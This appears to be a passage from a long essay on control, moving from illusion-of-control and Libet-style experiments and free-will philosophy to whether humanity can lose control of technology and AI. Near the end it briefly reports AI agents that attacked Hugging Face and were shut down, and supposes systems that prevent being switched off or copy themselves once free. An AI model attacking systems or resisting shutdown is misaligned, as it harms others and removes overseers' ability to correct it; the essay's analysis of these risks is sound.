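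Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, tested the effect of choosing in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first nine, people who chose a lottery number or a chocolate were no more hopeful about it than people who received one at random. To check whether their measures could have detected a difference, the researchers then gave people 50 cents and let them bet any part of it on one of six numbers. When every number had a 35 per cent chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, so that choosing helped, choosers bet 25 cents on average and the others 20. These people seem to have noticed whether a choice gave them control.

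A small effect did appear when Klusowski and colleagues asked for exact probabilities. One of three boxes contained a dollar, and choosers put the chance that it was in their box at 35.6 per cent, while the others said 32.1 per cent. But a gap like this can arise without choice changing anybody's mind. Suppose one person in ten believes that the middle box has a 60 per cent chance and the other two have 20 per cent each, while everyone else thinks the boxes are equal. If people can choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate is

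0.9 × 33.3% + 0.1 × 60% = 36%

If people receive a box at random, the believers get the middle one only a third of the time, and the average stays at 33.3 per cent. To test this explanation, the researchers asked some people for their estimates before they had a box. In two experiments, 33 and 26 per cent of them already thought the boxes had unequal chances, despite having read that the chances were equal. Choosing a box didn't strengthen such beliefs.

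Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. The share giving unequal estimates was 22.0 per cent among choosers, 22.2 per cent among those who got a random box, and 20.7 per cent among those who answered beforehand. Superstitious people and people with gambling problems were more likely to give unequal estimates. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) reports that Anton Kühberger and three colleagues had already failed to replicate Langer's result in four experiments in 1995.

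Clark and Wohl suspect that these tests misrepresent Langer's claim. Lottery players pick their children's birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and Langer never said that choosing alone produced the illusion. The evidence for other sources has held up better. In an experiment with Jane Roth, also published in 1975, Langer had people guess the results of 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was told they were right half the time. Those told they were right mostly at the start thought they had done better and expected to do better in future. FORRT's page on replications of this study, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists a successful online replication from 2022 with a smaller effect than expected. So people sometimes imagine control over chance events, but less readily than textbooks have suggested.

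#### Are depressed people more realistic?

In a study Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, students chose whether to press a button and then estimated how much control this gave them over a light. According to The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn't mean you're more realistic*, the depressed students judged their control more accurately, while the others overestimated it. Many people concluded that good mental health depends on overestimating one's control.

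Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the study in 2022. According to MindBlog's *Sadder but Wiser?* (2022), they found no association between depressive symptoms and bias in people's estimates of control. One failed replication can't rule out the effect in some groups, but it removes much of the reason to think that depressed people judge their control more accurately than others do.

#### Underestimating control

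Experiments on the illusion of control mostly find overestimates because they often use situations such as lotteries, where people have no control and any mistake must be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also tested people who did have control. As Collins (2016) summarises the design in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85 per cent of the time, and judged it accurately when clicking always worked.

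This is what we would expect from people who are unsure and hedge. Suppose someone starts with a guess of 50 per cent and gives it a weight of 0.3, with 0.7 for what she observes:

estimate = 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × true control

A person who follows this formula will estimate her control at 15 per cent when she has none, about 26 per cent when she has 15, and about 75 per cent when she has 85. She overestimates low control and underestimates high control, so an experimenter who tested her only on lotteries, where she has no control, would wrongly conclude that she generally overestimates it. The formula fails when the mouse always works, perhaps because there is then little to be unsure about.

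The data behind this finding should be treated with some caution. Researchers have alleged fabrication in several of Francesca Gino's other papers, which she denies, and Moore states on Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* that Gino handled all the data files for this one. He also says that a direct replication of the second of its three studies largely agreed with the original.

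Moore also says, in Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, that people are very uncertain about how much they control their careers, health and friendships. People have only partial control over these, so they could easily overestimate or underestimate it. A smoker who thinks that nothing she does affects her health is underestimating her control, and that mistake could shorten her life by years.

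### Does the conscious decision come too late?

Even someone who judged her influence over her own life perfectly might be wrong about where it came from. She thinks her hand rises because she decides to raise it. Several well-known experiments seem to show that the brain starts such a movement before the person decides to make it.

#### Libet's clock

In the early 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. When people hadn't planned the moment in advance, it began on average about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The reported urge came only about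 200 milliseconds before. The brain therefore seemed to be preparing the movement for about a third of a second before the person was aware of wanting to move.

Libet thought a person could still consciously veto the movement in the time that remained. Others went further and took the build-up to be the real decision, and the feeling of deciding to be a delayed awareness of it.

The timing depends on people's ability to say when they felt an urge. William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that playing a tone shortly after people pressed a button changed when they said they had decided to press it. The tone came after the decision, so people must partly reconstruct when they decided. It is also doubtful that the build-up is a decision. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller played a tone to tell people to decide whether to tap a key, and found much the same brain signal whether or not they tapped. The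 neuroscientist Patrick Haggard objected that a decision prompted by a tone may use a different brain circuit from a spontaneous one.

#### Schurger's noise

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene gave a different explanation of the readiness potential in 2012. In their model, activity in the motor system drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when it happens to cross a threshold. If x is the level of activity, then in each short time Δt it changes by

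Δx = (I − kx) × Δt + noise

I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from agreeing to move at some point. k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. For example, if I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, x would settle at 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the person would never move without noise, so the exact moment of movement depends on noise.

Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. They therefore include only activity that crossed the threshold for movement. A river that rises and falls at random will also, on average, have been rising just before it overflows, but this doesn't show that the flood was already certain an hour earlier. Similarly, the start of the build-up in Libet's averages need not be the moment when the brain decided to move.

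Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people who were waiting to move spontaneously. They had to move as soon as they heard a click, which came at unpredictable times. If activity drifts, some clicks should come when it is already close to the threshold, and people should respond faster to those clicks. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up of activity that began before the click.

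In this model, the movement is settled when activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the hand moves. People report the urge at about that time, so there may be no hidden decision in Libet's third of a second. But the model doesn't show that the conscious urge causes the movement, because the urge might be only how crossing the threshold feels. Other models can also produce a similar build-up.

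Flexing a wrist for no reason is also a poor example of controlling one's own life. In 2019, Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe and colleagues compared pointless choices with important ones. People chose between two charities by pressing a button with the left or right hand. In some rounds the chosen charity could receive $1,000, and in others both would get $500 whatever the person did. The readiness potential appeared before the pointless presses but was absent, or at least much weaker, before the ones that mattered. Random drift in brain activity may therefore settle a choice mainly when people have no reason to prefer one option.

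A 2008 brain-scanning experiment is often cited as stronger support for Libet. Up to ten seconds before people were aware of choosing, researchers could predict which of two buttons they would press, with about 60 per cent accuracy compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such predictions may reflect a slight leaning rather than a decision already made, just as I might predict a friend's lunch from her mood this morning before she has decided what to eat.

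#### Wegner's mouse

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tried in 1999 to produce a false feeling of will. A participant and a confederate posing as another participant jointly moved a small board on top of a computer mouse, which moved a cursor around a picture of many small objects. Every so often they stopped, and the participant rated how much they themselves had intended the stop. On some rounds, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop at a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones.

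People were more inclined to say they had intended a forced stop if they heard the word one or five seconds before it than if they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Wegner concluded that people infer their own agency, feeling that they willed something if a matching thought came just before it and they can see no other cause. In his view, this feeling is not a direct perception of the will.

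He may be right about the feeling, but that doesn't mean intentions never cause anything, just as optical illusions don't mean that people never see. The trick also needed another person's hand on the mouse. When people reach for a cup alone, the thought and the movement are rarely disconnected in this way.

Intentions formed well in advance are also harder to dismiss than last-moment urges. In 2002, Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran gave students information about heart disease and asked them to plan when and where they would exercise in the coming week. Of these students, 91 per cent exercised, compared with 35 per cent of those who got the information but made no plan and 38 per cent of those who did neither. Alfred Mele has used findings of this kind to argue that conscious intentions matter. A sceptic can answer that the brain process underlying the plan caused the students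 to exercise, and that being conscious of it added nothing. That is possible, but it is a general puzzle about how minds relate to brains, which Libet's clock experiments don't help to solve.

A person can control a small movement even if the conscious urge to make it comes too late to cause it. A tennis player returning a fast serve has perhaps half a second, too little to deliberate about each joint, but she still controls the return because what she sees of the ball guides her arm. She also decided to stand further back after losing three points in a row. The kind of control needed to keep a ball in court depends on whether her aims and information about the ball shape what she does, even if she becomes aware of some of this only afterwards.

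### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson's argument doesn't depend on experiments. He gave a well-known version of it in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People do what they do, when they act for reasons, because of how they are mentally: their desires, values and ways of thinking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, a person must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that matter.
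3. To be ultimately responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. But to choose how to be, she must already have had some principles for choosing.
5. To be responsible for those principles, she must have chosen them too, using still earlier principles.
6. This would have to go back for ever, and nobody has made infinitely many choices. So nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

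A woman who gives up a bad temper seems to deserve some credit, because she worked at it. But she worked at it because she cared about her children's happiness and had the patience to keep trying. If she got that concern and patience from her parents, she didn't choose to have those traits. If she cultivated them deliberately, then something else in her made her want to, and we can ask whether she chose that.

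Strawson's conclusion doesn't depend on whether earlier causes determine everything. If a chance event in a person's brain had made her patient, she would have been lucky, but no more responsible for her character. This is why his conclusion is harder to escape than the worry that the laws of physics leave no room for choice.

Strawson uses "ultimate" responsibility to mean the kind that could make it just to send someone to hell forever, even if this did nobody any good. Many people who call themselves responsible probably mean something weaker, but he thinks most people feel responsible in this strong sense, at least when they face a hard moral choice and it seems entirely up to them.

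Dennett replies by comparing the regress with a puzzle from the philosopher David Sanford, which seems to prove that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there were any mammals, there would have to be infinitely many, and there have been only finitely many. Dennett's answer is that mammals evolved from reptile-like ancestors so gradually that no single birth produced the first one. He thinks people become responsible gradually too, starting as babies who aren't responsible for anything and usually being responsible by the time they are adults.

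This seems right about ordinary responsibility, but Strawson can reply that the comparison fails for ultimate responsibility. Each generation of early mammals was a little more mammal-like than the one before. But if a child has no ultimate responsibility for her first traits, it is hard to see how acting on them could give her even a little for the next ones.

So the regress looks sound to the extent that responsibility requires choosing oneself from scratch. Control doesn't require that, because someone can reliably bring about what she wants regardless of where her wants came from. The woman who mastered her temper noticed when she was about to shout, left the room, and over the months shouted less. She controlled her temper even if she was lucky to have the patience to do it.

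### Guidance control

Compatibilist philosophers think that free will, or at least moral responsibility, can exist even if everything has earlier causes. Fischer and Ravizza give one of the most detailed versions of this view in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They distinguish guidance control, which depends on how an action actually comes about, from regulative control, which also requires that the person could have done something else.

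Fischer and Ravizza illustrate the difference between regulative control and guidance control with a learner called Sally, who is driving a driving-school car with two sets of controls. She steers to the right, and the instructor does nothing. If she had been about to go any other way, he would have steered the car right himself. Sally lacks regulative control because she couldn't have made the car go anywhere else. She still has guidance control, because her own steering turns it right. Fischer and Ravizza argue that guidance control is enough for responsibility. If so, someone could be responsible for her actions even if earlier causes had left her only one way to act.

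On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the process behind an action must respond to reasons. The person must recognise reasons in a fairly regular and intelligible pattern. Someone who thinks that £100 is a good reason to skip a cigarette, but that £1,000 isn't, fails this test. The process must also be able to act on reasons, but this requirement is much weaker. It is met if the person would do otherwise in at least one possible case where she had a good enough reason to.

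Mele objects that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Someone with a severe fear of going out might leave home only if there were a fire, and we would hardly say that he controls whether he goes out. Fischer and Ravizza want to allow for weak-willed people, who know what they should do but don't do it, because such people often deserve blame. But control comes in degrees, so someone who would leave home for a fire, a sick friend or a good concert has more control than someone who would leave only for a fire.

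The process must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza say that as people grow up, they take responsibility for how they make decisions by learning to see that their choices have effects and to accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Most adults share this history, and nobody has to have created themselves to have it.

### Dennett and the puppet

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris thinks all such accounts evade the problem. In *Free Will* (2012), he sums up compatibilism as the creed that "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." He thinks people feel free when they act on their desires but didn't choose those desires, and that thoughts appear in the mind without the thinker producing them.

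Dennett answers by distinguishing causing something from controlling it. A puppeteer wants a puppet to do certain things, watches it and pulls a string when it goes wrong. A person's genes and upbringing caused her to be as she is, but they have no plans for her and don't watch what she does. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett wrote that the past doesn't control people, just as NASA can't control a spacecraft that is out of range. If her genes and upbringing are only causes, she does most of the steering herself, by comparing what is happening with what she wants.

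Dennett equates free will with autonomy, a vulnerable kind of self-control that people have to acquire and can lose. Addiction and dementia can weaken it, and so can being too easy to read. If a card player's face gives away every hand, her opponents will soon more or less control what she does by choosing when to raise. She can learn to keep a straight face, or stop playing with them. This kind of freedom is worth protecting because people can have more or less of it. If everyone were equally a puppet, the player's only reason to learn to hide her hand would be to lose less money.

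People can also use their knowledge of their own weaknesses. Someone who knows that she drinks too much at parties can drive there to give herself a reason to stay sober. She is treating her future self as something she can predict and steer. This is a modest form of self-creation, and Strawson would point out that her prudence had earlier causes, but it gives her more control over how much she drinks.

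### The sceptics' rejoinder

Harris replied to Dennett in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014) that compatibilists change the subject. He compares them to someone who answers questions about the lost city of Atlantis by saying that Atlantis is really Sicily, and then talks about Sicily. Self-control exists, as Sicily does, but Harris thinks that people who believe in free will mean that they could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances and are the conscious source of their thoughts.

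Compatibilists can reply that their account of free will preserves some of what many people hoped for from the kind Harris rejects. Surveys and experiments on what ordinary people mean by free will have given mixed results, which seem to depend on how researchers put the question. The word doesn't matter much for control. Even if compatibilists conceded the term to Harris, it would still matter whether people can steer their lives by what they value.

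The objection from fairness is more serious. Dennett has compared life to a marathon in which a small head start makes little difference by the end, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Neil Levy argues in *Hard Luck* (2011) that luck often widens early differences instead. A child who finds reading slightly easier reads more, gets better at it, and goes to a better school. Someone who began with less self-control may have fewer chances to develop it. People may then differ greatly in how well they can guide their own lives because of early advantages that no one deserved.

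This is a strong objection to the idea that people fully deserve what happens to them, but it doesn't support the idea that nobody controls anything. The objection depends on self-control being real and valuable, since otherwise it wouldn't be unfair that some people have more of it through luck. Pereboom, who denies that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, likewise accepts that people deliberate and respond to reasons. He would still restrain a dangerous man, for much the same reason that doctors quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, without claiming that the man deserves to suffer.

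### What would each claim take away?

If people overestimate their influence, they should be less confident about lotteries, and perhaps about share prices. They should also check whether they underestimate their influence in areas where their actions make a difference. Evidence that people overestimate their control can't show that they have none anywhere, because researchers can measure an overestimate only by comparing it with the control people really have. In the mouse experiment, people sometimes had 85 or 100 per cent control.

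If conscious urges come too late to start simple movements, then a moment of awareness does not launch every action. This would be surprising, and it would count against theories in which a conscious self controls behaviour. Neither Libet nor Wegner showed that consciousness never affects behaviour at all. If it never did, the loss would be much greater, since nobody would ever do anything because of how it felt. Even then, a brain that weighed a person's reasons would behave differently from one that didn't.

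If nobody is the ultimate source of what they are, nobody deserves endless punishment, and probably nobody deserves to suffer merely because they did wrong. Pride in one's talents would also look rather foolish, though people would still have those talents and could decide what to do with them.

None of this removes the difference between someone who acts on her own reasons and someone whom others coerce or manipulate. Suppose two women each take £5,000 out of the bank, one to buy a car and the other because a kidnapper is waiting outside. Both respond to reasons, since the kidnapper's victim has a good reason to do what he says. But if the buyer learns that the car has a cracked engine, she keeps her money or looks for another car. The victim will withdraw the money as long as the threat remains, whatever she learns about better uses for it. If the kidnapper asks for £6,000, she withdraws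 £6,000. What she does now depends on his plans instead of her own. This difference between the women remains whether or not either woman chose her character or felt the urge to sign before her hand moved.

Manipulation is less obvious because the victim may feel entirely free. Othello kills Desdemona for what he takes to be good reasons, and nobody forces him to. But Iago chooses what evidence Othello gets, watches how he reacts, and supplies a stolen handkerchief to strengthen his suspicion. This makes Iago much like a puppeteer. A husband who was just as jealous, and just as unable to choose his nature, might have questioned a few more people, and the truth could have changed his mind.

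Many cases fall in between. Advertisers and parents both shape what people want, and it isn't always clear when influence becomes manipulation. It usually matters whether the person being influenced could find out what the influencer is doing, and whether she would keep acting the same way if she did. These questions have answers even if every desire has a cause, and the answers matter to anyone who doesn't want to be manipulated as Othello was.

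## If humanity never had control, is there anything to lose?

People who can each control their own lives may still be unable to control their civilisation, just as drivers in a traffic jam control their cars but not the jam. Some writers think technology develops this way, and that AI can't take control of its development away from people because they never had that control.

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), Edward A. Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, argues roughly as follows:

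1. To control technology, somebody would have to decide how it turns out.
2. Humanity as a whole doesn't, because billions of people can't collectively control anything.
3. Engineers don't, because their tools and users shape the outcome more than their own decisions do.
4. Nobody else does either.
5. So nobody controls technology, and people can't lose control that they never had.

Lee mentions investors and politicians but says little to rule them out, and mostly defends the claim about engineers. For most of his 40 years of writing software, he thought of his programs as his own creations. He now compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries because he carried it home, when other people had grown the food and built the car. He uses the term "digital creationism" for the idea that every feature of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate choice. In his view, engineers are a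 source of mutations in a Darwinian process, where the technologies that spread best survive. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, so teenagers may have shaped it more than its engineers did.

He borrows the French philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy earlier boats, and nobody copies a boat that sank, so in a sense the sea determines the boats' design.

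But the Breton fishermen wanted boats that came home, and they got them by copying the ones that did. This trial and error gave them a slow kind of control. Selection works against people only when what survives differs from what they want, for example if the boats that caught the most fish also emptied the fishing grounds. Designers can also predict problems before a ship sails. The slides for Lee's lecture *Are We In Control?* (2022) show the Vasa, a Swedish warship that sank on its first voyage in 1628. Naval architects now calculate a ship's stability before it is built.

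The groceries example doesn't support his conclusion very well either. Lee chose what went into the bag, so he could control what he had for dinner without having grown any of the food, much as a person can control her temper without having chosen her character.

### Ellul and Winner

The idea that technology follows its own course is much older than Lee's essay. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique" had become autonomous. By technique he meant all the methods people have rationally worked out for efficiency, including management and propaganda as well as machines. In his view, once one method is measurably better than the others, people adopt it without really choosing. He wrote that if surgeons become able to do a new operation, they no longer have a choice about whether to do it.

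This claim is too strong. Patients turn down feasible operations every day, and nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys, though a market would probably increase the supply efficiently. Ellul himself denied being a fatalist. In a foreword to the American edition, he said his forecast would be wrong if enough people saw the danger and decided to change course.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A school might buy a test to find out how well its pupils read, and a few years later mainly want high scores. No one forced the school to change its goal, and its staff may not remember doing so.

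Reverse adaptation is better evidence that people can lose control than that they never had it, since the school had a goal of its own before it adapted. Winner also thought people could do something about it, and suggested deliberately disconnecting parts of technical systems for a while to find out what people had come to depend on and whether they wanted to depend on it.

### Traps that nobody chose

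*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) explains how a whole society can keep doing something that all its members hate. Alexander calls uncoordinated competition "Moloch", a name he takes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch was an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone ran one, each farm would earn $700. But a farmer who turns his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. The others have the same incentive, so eventually the lake is polluted and all the farmers are poor.

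Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and suggests assuming that they are 95 per cent selfish instead. That would help in some traps, but not in this one. Suppose a farmer values a dollar in another farmer's pocket at 5 cents. Running his filter is then worth

1 + 999 × 0.05 ≈ $51

to him, and it costs $300. He would have to value his neighbours' dollars at about 30 cents each before he ran it. A fine of $300 a month for polluting would work much better, even if the farmers were perfectly selfish, and they would all have good reason to vote for it.

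Alexander agrees that rules like this work. He lists four things that have kept competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination through laws, customs and friendships. He worries that technology will weaken them, partly because employers with machines would no longer depend on human workers, a point Kulveit and colleagues also make.

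His essay gives good reasons to think that a great deal of what happens is under nobody's control, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Lee's. He wants humans, or something that respects humans, to take control for the first time. They would do this by building a superintelligence, which he calls a Gardener, to end destructive competition. So someone can accept that humanity has never been in control and still think a great deal is at stake.

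### Values that have always drifted

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about values. No generation has kept its children's values the same as its own. Many fourteenth-century Europeans would be appalled by how their descendants live and what they believe, and our descendants will probably appal us, with or without AI. Hanson therefore thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, and he would rather people thought of AIs as a kind of descendant. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's related complaint that people who worry about AI "other" the machines by treating them as alien.

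People have never been able to fix the values of the future, but they have had some influence, because parents teach children and the old sometimes persuade the young. If each generation kept 90 per cent of the previous generation's values, about half would be gone after seven generations, or roughly two centuries. An AI that shared only half our values would be equally different in a single step. Hanson could answer that the speed shouldn't matter if the result is the same. But over two centuries, people can notice that a change is going badly and revive something their grandparents valued. They also keep needing food, feeling pain and loving their children, which limits how far their values are likely to drift, and a machine might have no such limits.

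Hanson has more recently warned that modern culture may be drifting in damaging directions because there are now too few separate cultures for the bad ones to fail and the good ones to spread. If he is right, that is a reason to want more influence over how values change.

### From "never complete" to "nothing to lose"

Lee ends his essay by saying that people shouldn't give up, because they can nudge the process, and "even a supertanker can be redirected by gentle nudging". Here he concedes most of what his opponents need. A captain who can bring a supertanker into harbour controls it, even though it takes miles to turn and she can't change the tide. If the rudder jams, she has lost something important. When Lee says that people never had control, he seems to mean that they never decided in detail how technology would turn out, whereas people who fear losing control are mostly afraid of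 losing the ability to nudge it.

He is more careful elsewhere. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), where he introduces his book of that name, he claims only that people are less in control than they tend to think. He also admits there that people who fear losing control of AI won't find it reassuring that they never really had it. More recently, he has answered the question of whether people are in control with "not really" rather than "no."

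Control comes in degrees, and people can have it at one level without having it at another, as Chin and colleagues showed with their delivery company. Ignoring this would mean excusing some terrible things. Drought, disease and his ruler kept a West African farmer in 1750 from fully controlling his life, but slavers who captured him and sold him overseas still took a great deal from him.

Something similar can happen to a whole country. In eighteenth-century Poland, any member of parliament could block a law and end the session, and foreign powers bribed members to do so. Few states have had less of a "we" in control. In 1791 the Poles adopted a constitution that abolished this veto. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of the country, which didn't regain its independence until 1918. By Lee's reasoning, the Poles had no control to lose. But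 they had been able to see that their government didn't work and to change it, and the partition took that ability from them.

People have comparable means of changing course today, though each could stop working:

| What people can do | A time when it worked | What could stop it working |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted not to start up a finished nuclear power plant | The government can't function without the system that voters reject |
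| Strike | In 2023 American screenwriters won limits on how studios use AI | Machines can do the strikers' work |
| Refuse to buy | In 2015 Google stopped selling the first version of its Glass spectacles to the public | Sellers no longer depend on human customers |
| Repeal a law | In 1933 the United States ended Prohibition | Lawmakers get all their information from the system they would be restricting |
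| Switch off | In July 2026 OpenAI ended the runs of agents that had attacked Hugging Face | The system prevents it, or too many lives depend on the system |

None of these amounts to control of civilisation, but together they give people a fair chance of undoing a mistake. Even a small chance is much better than none. If people have a 20 per cent chance each year of reversing a bad decision, the decision will last five years on average. At 2 per cent it will last 50 years, and at zero it will last for ever. People with little control may therefore have more to fear from losing all of it than people with a lot of control have from losing most of it.

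Alexander describes what having no chance at all might be like. In his imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anybody who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate this, but none can safely be the first to stop. Nobody controls that country or ours, but most people would be very unhappy to move there.

Lee's case is strongest in the last row of the table. He asks in his slides what would happen if people had to shut down all the computers on the planet. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. An off switch gives people little control if using it would do too much damage. But they seldom need to switch everything off at once, and they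 can limit the damage by making sure that no single system is indispensable.

People might also go on using some means of control after these had stopped having any effect. Lee points out that businesses have paid to have creatures from the game Pokémon GO appear near their doors, to attract customers who think they are only chasing monsters. If machines could steer voters as easily, people would still hold elections, but the results would reflect what the machines had shown them. For the same reason, he doubts that keeping a human in the loop helps much.

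#### What Lee gets right

Lee's argument does count against any promise that people will have full control of advanced AI. People have never fully controlled cars or the internet, and it is hard to see why a more capable technology would be easier to control. He is also right that teaching engineers ethics wouldn't be enough, because a bad outcome may come from the market they sell to, the tools they inherited or the habits of their users. In *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines* (2020), he suggests that accepting this could lead to better policies. For example, he thinks privacy laws have achieved little except annoying pop-ups because they try to change only what companies do, even though users will give up their privacy after being warned. He would also educate the public and use incentives and penalties to influence how people use technology.

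Grumbach, Resta and Torlone, in *Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, think governments may be under an illusion of control when they regulate AI. They argue that a country's choice between market freedom, lawsuits and detailed rules depends much more on its history and culture than on what works. That is probably true, but a law can still work even if legislators chose it for cultural reasons.

One of their own examples is a convention to protect the ozone layer. Under a later protocol to that convention, countries have phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying ozone. This also makes Lee's claim that outlawing specific technologies won't be effective look too sweeping, though the chemicals were an easier case than AI because only a few companies made them and there were good substitutes. Given both examples, it seems better to ask which institutions can change the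 course of a technology, and how to keep them working, than to ask whether "humanity" is in control.

### Is more human control always better?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people should want control over AI. Nyholm doubts that they always should, and calls the question of when complete control is good "the new control problem". Self-control is usually good, and many philosophers think it is good in itself, but controlling another adult is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Whether control over an AI is good may depend on whether it is more like self-control or more like controlling another person.

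Control over an AI sometimes resembles self-control. If a hospital uses an AI to pursue its own goals, we can think of the system as part of how the hospital acts. Losing control of it would be a failure of self-control, a little like getting drunk and then losing control of one's car. But when Elon Musk presented a human-shaped robot in 2021, he promised that people would be able to outrun and overpower it. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks wanting complete control over a machine that looks and behaves like a person would still be distasteful because of what it would symbolise. Yet lacking that control might be dangerous. He advises against building humanlike robots without a very good reason, or at least suggests showing that one finds it distasteful to control them.

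This is fairly persuasive about robots with faces, but many AI systems now talk like people without having bodies, so developers can't avoid the problem by changing a robot's shape. The comparison with self-control also leaves out the harm that control can do to others. A general whose army obeys him perfectly may be a model of self-control, but he can still order it to invade a neighboring country. A company's control over its AI might similarly benefit the company and harm everyone else.

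Nyholm objects to complete control over AIs. Vacek replied in 2023 and, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, suggested that limited yet considerable control is desirable. This seems right, and probably would be even if some AIs turned out to be persons. Courts can imprison a violent man and hospitals can suspend a careless surgeon, and hardly anyone thinks this treats them as slaves. An AI that was a person might have a strong claim not to be property, but not a claim to break into other people's computers without being stopped.

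#### Carlsmith on wanting too much control

Carlsmith explores the wish for control in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He uses "yang" for the urge to act and control, and "yin" for receptiveness and letting go. In a 2024 lecture on the series, he traces much of the worry about AI to what he calls deep atheism, a distrust of both nature and intelligence. On this view, the universe doesn't care what happens to anyone, and minds don't become good just by becoming smarter. Someone who believes this will want to steer anything important themselves rather than leave it to chance or to other minds.

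But this reasoning also applies to other people. If small differences in values lead to enormous differences in outcome once a superintelligence acts on them, you would have reason to fear a superintelligent version of your best friend or your mother, and they would have the same reason to fear you. Everyone who followed the argument to its conclusion would want to rule the universe, which is what they feared the AI would want.

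Carlsmith finds this tendency in Alexander's Gardener. Alexander writes that a central authority with a god's-eye view brings the risk of another Stalin, but Carlsmith thinks he ends up willing to run much of that risk. Carlsmith agrees that AI is dangerous and doesn't want people simply to give up control. But he points out that attempts to fix a partner or plan a whole economy have often gone badly, and that societies developed checks and balances, individual rights and tolerance partly in response to such failures. He is equally critical of people who would let competition run and welcome whatever wins, and asks whether they would still welcome the winner if it put people in camps.

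Carlsmith's point matters here because "humans stay in control" could describe a world in which one person controls all the machines. Everyone else would have lost the levers in the table, just as they would if the machines had taken them.

### Losses that people would accept

People sometimes give up control and are glad they did. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, because it thought ministers would be tempted to cut them before elections. Parliament could take the power back, but it never has. Britain also lost control of most of its colonies in the decades after 1945. It gave up some of them very unwillingly, but few people in Britain today would want them back.

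These examples suggest asking whether the people who lose control would accept the loss if they understood it and thought it over. British voters today would presumably accept both. The farmer would not have accepted capture, and the Poles would not have accepted partition. Many people might happily let a machine do their tax returns, or even manage the electricity grid.

Reverse adaptation makes this test harder to apply, since people may accept a loss only because it has changed them. The people of a town might say they are content after letting AI advisers draw up the town's budget for 30 years. If they can still read the accounts, hear from critics and take back control of the budget, their contentment is good evidence that the arrangement suits them. It is much weaker evidence if the advisers also choose what news they see and nobody in the town remembers how to draw up a budget. The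 same problem applies to Hanson's descendants, who will probably approve of their own values whatever those are, so we can't judge the drift by their approval.

It therefore helps to ask people beforehand, while they can still refuse, and to keep the loss reversible long enough to find out whether they regret it. Some losses can't be reversed. Parents give up control of their children for good, and most think they should. If AI systems one day became persons with decent values, people might decide on reflection to let them go in the same way. But parents have about 18 years to get to know a child first, and an AI system, unlike a child, could make a million copies of itself as soon as it was free to.
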